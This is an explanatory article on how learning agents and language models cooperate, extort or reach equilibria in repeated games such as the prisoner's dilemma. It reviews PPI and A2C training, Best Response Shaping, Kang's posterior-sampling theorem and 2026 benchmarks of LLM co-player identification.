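Each learning agent played half its matches against another learner and half against a fixed policy drawn at random. A fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nothing in the agent's input showed which kind of co-player it had.

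Most random policies give an agent little reason to cooperate. Suppose a co-player reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability $p$ after cooperation and $q$ after defection. Cooperating loses the agent 1 now and gains it $2(p-q)$ on average in the next round, so without discounting it raises the agent's total payoff only if $p-q>1/2$. If $p$ and $q$ are drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$, this happens one time in eight. The policies in the pool also reacted to their own last move, but the example suggests that this half of the training mostly rewarded defection.

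### Two training algorithms

Both algorithms train a recurrent network, which updates a memory of 128 numbers after every round. In the first, a standard method called advantage actor-critic (A2C), the network outputs the probability of each action and an estimate of future reward. Training makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it exceed the estimate.

The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the whole record of a match, including the agent's own actions. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the value $Q(h,a)$ of each action $a$ after history $h$. It then plays

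$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta Q(h,a)}$$

where $p(a\mid h)$ is the network's prediction of its own next action and $\beta$ controls how far the estimated values shift that prediction. After every 20,000 matches, a fresh network trains on all the matches so far, so the improved behaviour becomes part of the next prediction. This happens 30 times. The first network learns from 200,000 matches between random fixed policies.

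(The paper gives $\beta=0.01$. At that value, an action worth 1 point more would gain only 1% in relative probability each time, too little to explain the results, so 0.01 is probably the value of $1/\beta$.)

### Reaching a best response within a match

To see whether the agents adapt, Weis and colleagues trained a PPI agent only against random fixed policies and then tested it against particular ones. Within a single match, it moved towards the best response to each, as did an A2C agent. The agents learned to identify their co-player in this much smaller game, whereas in Overcooked, training with a varied pool sometimes produced a single compromise policy.

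When half the matches were between learners, the learners ended up cooperating with each other under both algorithms. Partway through training, they started each match by trying to take advantage of each other, then cooperated more as the match went on. They mostly defected against fixed policies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

### Two changes that bring back defection

Weis and colleagues repeated the training without the fixed policies, so the agents played only each other. Both algorithms ended in mutual defection. For PPI, they also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so the first network was trained only on co-players that didn't react to anything.

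In another version, the agents still trained with the mixed pool, but before each match they received the co-player's probabilities if it was a fixed policy, or a row of zeros if it was a learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection, although they had strictly more information.

Extra information can't lower the payoff of a best response to a given co-player, but it can change how two learners treat each other. An agent that knows it faces a learner can adopt one policy for all such matches, and if both learners always defect, neither gains by changing alone. Without this information, the agent must infer from the co-player's moves whether cooperating raises its payoff, so the co-player can influence it by rewarding cooperation. Hiding the co-player's type usually makes a best response harder to find, but here it helped the agents cooperate.

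### Extorting a best-responder

Weis and colleagues next froze the agent that had trained against fixed policies and trained a new agent against it alone. The frozen agent still adapted during each match, but its weights did not change, so this was ordinary best-response training against a fixed co-player. The new agent learned extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation worthwhile for the co-player but keeps the larger share of the reward. Press and Dyson described such policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012.

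For example, suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its co-player cooperates and always defects after its co-player defects. Here $p-q=0.8$, so the co-player's best response is to cooperate in every round. The extorter then averages $0.8\times1+0.2\times2=1.2$ per round, and the co-player averages $0.8\times1-0.2\times1=0.6$. If the extorter lowers its 80% to just above 50%, it earns nearly 1.5 and the co-player earns almost nothing, but cooperating is still the co-player's best response.

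In the experiments, the extorter earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. With PPI, it earned less than the 1 point per round that steady cooperation would have earned, but still more than its victim. Weis and colleagues suspected from the A2C agent's irregular play that it had learned a complex adversarial strategy against that particular frozen network.

An agent with a small best-response gap can therefore still get a bad deal. The victim in the example has a gap of zero but earns half as much as its co-player.

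### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

When Weis and colleagues trained two PPI extorters against each other, cooperation rose both within matches and over the course of training.

The 80% extorter helps explain why. If two copies play each other, a chance defection leads to retaliation, and eventually both defect in the same round. From then on they always defect and earn 0. But either could earn 0.6 per round by always cooperating, because the other would cooperate in return 80% of the time. Training therefore pushes both players to cooperate more often, and as they do, both payoffs can approach 1.

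This pressure depends on both players continuing to react to each other. If one of them cooperated unconditionally, the other would gain by defecting. In the mixed pool, the random fixed policies keep agents adapting, because an agent that stopped would do worse against them. The two extorters trained together without this pool, and some pairs of A2C agents returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

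Weis and colleagues' explanation builds on work by Meulemans and colleagues, who used naive learners that often updated their weights and slower learners that learned to influence those updates. In the new experiments, one network has both roles. It adapts to its co-player during a match, and over many matches its weights change in ways that influence how co-players adapt. Weis and colleagues expect this to carry over to large pretrained models, but they tested only small networks in one game.

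### Best Response Shaping

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, had earlier built the best-responding co-player into the training method. They call it the detective. It learns to respond well to many versions of the agent, using simulated games to find out how the current version behaves. The agent then trains against the detective with the update direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_1\sum_t\big(\nabla\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla\log\pi_2(b_t\mid\pi_1,s_t)\big)\Big]$$

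where $R_1$ is the agent's total reward, $\pi_1$ and $a_t$ are its policy and action, and $\pi_2$ and $b_t$ are the detective's. The gradient is taken with respect to the agent's weights. Ordinary training has only the first term. The second takes account of how a change in the agent's policy would change the detective's actions.

The agent learned tit-for-tat in a six-round prisoner's dilemma with a tree search as the detective, but this required an additional objective that trained the agent against a copy of itself. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games this objective is equivalent to rewarding both players for their combined score.

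Without it, the agent learned a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Against either version of tit-for-tat, the detective does best by cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last. The agent totals −8 with ordinary tit-for-tat and −7 if it defects first, because the detective keeps cooperating after that defection. Two copies of this agent would defect against each other in every round.

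Aghajohari and colleagues also tested their agent in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid and each loses points when the other takes their coin. A search program that approximated the best response cooperated fully with their agent but exploited agents trained by POLA, an earlier method that anticipates only a few of the co-player's learning steps. Playing a copy of itself, the new agent earned 0.33, compared with 0.34 for two unconditional cooperators and 0.23 for two POLA agents. Against a player that always defected, the POLA agent retaliated more strongly, earning −0.03 compared with the new agent's −0.11.

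Without the self-play objective, the agents in the Coin Game learned to extort and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. In the mixed pool used by Weis and colleagues, agents learned to cooperate because each learner also faced other learners trying to extort it. They were not rewarded for each other's payoffs.

### Kang's sampling agents

Kang studies agents that sample the co-player's policy from a posterior and play a best response to each sample. Kang chose this rule because language models produce their answers partly at random, and other researchers' experiments suggest that these models don't reliably maximise expected payoff.

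To limit what an agent loses by relying on a single draw, scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Call a hypothesis harmless if every future policy of the agent would earn the same under it as against the true co-player, and let $\beta$ be the total probability of the other hypotheses. If $M$ is the best payoff available against the true co-player, the agent draws a harmless hypothesis with probability $1-\beta$ and then plays a policy that earns $M$ under all harmless hypotheses. Judged by its current beliefs, it therefore expects at least $(1-\beta)^2M$. No policy can expect more than $(1-\beta)M+\beta$, so the loss is at most

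$$\beta+\beta(1-\beta)M\le2\beta$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the sampled policy approaches a best response.

The main theorem assumes that, in an infinitely repeated game, every player's policy eventually becomes nearly optimal under that player's beliefs and every player learns to predict the moves that occur. Then, with probability one, from some round on, the players' future moves have almost the same distribution as in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The measure of closeness gives less weight to later rounds. The proof extends work by Kalai and Lehrer and by Norman.

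For the sampling agents, the result needs these conditions:

- The players see every action and know their own payoffs.
- At least one player can do as well with a fixed choice, when the others respond in their own interest, as it could by correctly anticipating the most hostile co-players. This excludes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.
- Each agent has a finite list of possible policies for the co-player. The true policy is on the list and has a positive probability from the start (the grain of truth).
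- During the match, the probability of the hypotheses that aren't harmless shrinks to zero.
- The agent carries out the plan it has selected.

Kang also covers agents that don't know their own payoffs and privately observe a noisy payoff after each round. The agent must know the distribution of the noise and have a finite list of possible payoff tables that includes the true one, but it doesn't need to learn anyone else's payoffs. Its beliefs must settle on tables that lead to the same decisions as the true table. If the agent still assigns probability $\alpha$ to misleading hypotheses about the co-player and $\delta$ to misleading payoff tables, its loss is at most $2\alpha+4\delta$.

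Agents that predict only the next move and respond to it have a weaker guarantee. Under similar conditions they reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

### How much the assumptions already contain

The result depends heavily on the requirement that misleading hypotheses lose their probability. For example, if the co-player is the partner that waits for three cooperations in a row, the agent has to find out that it isn't facing an unconditional defector, which earlier learners failed to do.

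Posterior sampling can do this if the agent follows each draw for long enough. In Kang's implementation, however, the agent draws a new hypothesis every round. If it gives the three-step partner a probability of 40%, it needs about 24 rounds on average to draw that hypothesis three times in a row. At 1%, it needs about a million rounds, whereas an agent that followed each draw for 21 rounds would need about 100 draws, or 2,100 rounds. The agent would avoid this problem if it met the condition of carrying out its selected plan, but an agent that redraws every round may not meet it.

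The grain of truth is also hard to arrange when two of these agents play each other, because each agent's finite list must include a policy that matches the other's entire procedure of inferring, sampling and planning. Kang's experiments used lists of simple rules, such as cooperating and punishing exploitation for three rounds. A sampling agent may come to behave like one of these rules, but its design doesn't ensure that.

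### The test with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in matches between two copies. There were 20 matches per setting. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, after which it continued with a probability of 75% per round. Kang compared three decision rules:

- **Direct choice:** the model names its next action, with its usual reasoning turned off.
- **Predict, then act:** the model predicts the co-player's next action, then chooses its own in response to that prediction.
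- **Sample and respond:** the model picks the co-player's policy from a list. Ordinary code simulates each policy the agent could follow against it and plays the next action of the best one.

Each of the five games had a cooperative pattern that players could sustain by caring about later rounds or by coordinating:

- In the battle of the sexes, the players meet every round, either always at the same place or by taking turns.
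- In the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate, and an exploited player defects for three rounds before forgiving.
- In the promotion game, two sellers take turns running a promotion, and a deviation leads to two rounds of price war.
- In the Samaritan's dilemma, a helper helps and the recipient works. If the recipient shirks, the help stops for good.
- In the lemons game, a seller provides high quality and a buyer buys. Cheating leads to three rounds of retaliation.

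Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The lenient score counted any action pair from a single-round equilibrium or from the cooperative pattern, so mutual defection passed in the prisoner's dilemma. The strict score counted only the cooperative pattern, which the prompt described in advance. The table shows the percentage of rounds that passed under direct choice, predict-then-act, and sample-and-respond, in that order.

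| Game | Lenient, payoffs known | Strict, payoffs known | Lenient, payoffs unknown | Strict, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15.0 / 72.7 |
| Promotion | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
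| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 5.0 / 75.0 |

The strict scores fit Kang's prediction that looking one round ahead isn't enough to sustain cooperation. But they are weak evidence of Qwen's own ability to plan, because the code does the planning in the successful rule. The prompt for all three rules also told the model to "strongly expect" the co-player to follow the cooperative policy, but only one rule passed the resulting label to a program that could calculate a best response to it.

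When the payoffs were unknown, the code also learned them, using the correct noise distribution and a list of payoff tables that included the true one. The printed prompts for the other two rules list past actions but no payoffs. None of the three rules lets the model reason at length and then choose its own action, which is how people would ordinarily use a reasoning model.

### What converges in each study

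In Weis and colleagues' work, convergence happens over many matches as training changes the weights, and they report a high rate of cooperation. They also define a predictive equilibrium, in which each network is the best available predictor of the matches its own policy helps produce. They prove that forms of this equilibrium exist, but not that training reaches one or that the players in it cooperate.

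Kang's theorem concerns a single endless match in which the weights stay fixed and only beliefs change. It predicts that play will come close to some equilibrium, but not which one or how soon. Permanent mutual defection would satisfy the theorem, though Weis and colleagues count it as failure in their two altered versions.

An agent that meets Kang's conditions could also be extorted. If its list included the 80% extorter, it would learn to cooperate in every round and earn 0.6 while the extorter earned 1.2. Kang's theorem requires every player to respond well to its beliefs, so it does not apply when a co-player commits to extortion.

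### Do current language models explore their co-players?

Kang cites research on how language models learn from examples in a prompt to argue that they update their beliefs approximately as Bayes' rule requires. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, from November 2026, gives reason to doubt that this holds when the model has to identify a co-player. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a distilled DeepSeek-R1, play 250 prisoner's dilemma matches against five fixed opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and showed only the last ten rounds.

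They measured the probability that the model gave to each opponent type and action, before it began reasoning and after it finished.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before → after | Probability of the best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
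| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped against four opponents but halved the probability of the best action against tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. Over the match, its probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% to 73%.

The high score against grim trigger is misleading because it is calculated separately for each round. Once the model has triggered the punishment, defection is the best action in every later round. The score doesn't include what the model lost by defecting in the first place.

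Some of the mistakes with tit-for-tat come from missing evidence. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record looks the same for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and an unconditional defector. The model could test for tit-for-tat by cooperating once, defecting while it waits to see the reaction, and then choosing its policy. If the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each round, this test loses 1 point when the opponent is not tit-for-tat and gains 3.6 when it is, so it is worth running if the chance of tit-for-tat exceeds about 22%. But the probability the model assigned to tit-for-tat tended to be close to 0 or 1, and the model rarely revised it when it was wrong. When that probability is close to 0, the model has no reason to run the test.

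A larger model won't necessarily do better. *Beyond Successful Play*, an October 2026 study, tested Qwen2.5 in a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models how other agents learn. The 3-billion-parameter version scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Asking for more reasoning produced no consistent gain for seekers. These Qwen models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't establish how those would play.

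Matching pennies, which Kang's theorem excludes, is difficult for language models in another way. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models struggled both to choose suitable odds for their moves and to make those moves unpredictable. An external source of randomness mostly solved the second problem, although some models declined to use it when their own prize rose. An opponent needed relatively few observations to earn more than its equilibrium payoff. What it learned from one copy of a model could also help it exploit other copies in similar settings.

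Comparing a player's early and late rewards can miss quick adaptation if the early period is too long. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models with a simple adaptive program over 2,000 hands of small games with hidden information. Against an opponent that always bet in Kuhn poker, the program's average reward rose from 0.14 in the first 100 hands to 0.34 afterwards. But its average barely changed between the first 1,000 hands and the last 1,000, because it had adapted early in the first half. The program's change fell within the range of the language models' changes, so a flat score on this measure could mean that a model adapted quickly or that it never adapted.

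*RevengeBench* (2026) tests exploration more directly. Its task is to work out a co-player's policy, written as a computer program, by running experiments on how it behaves.
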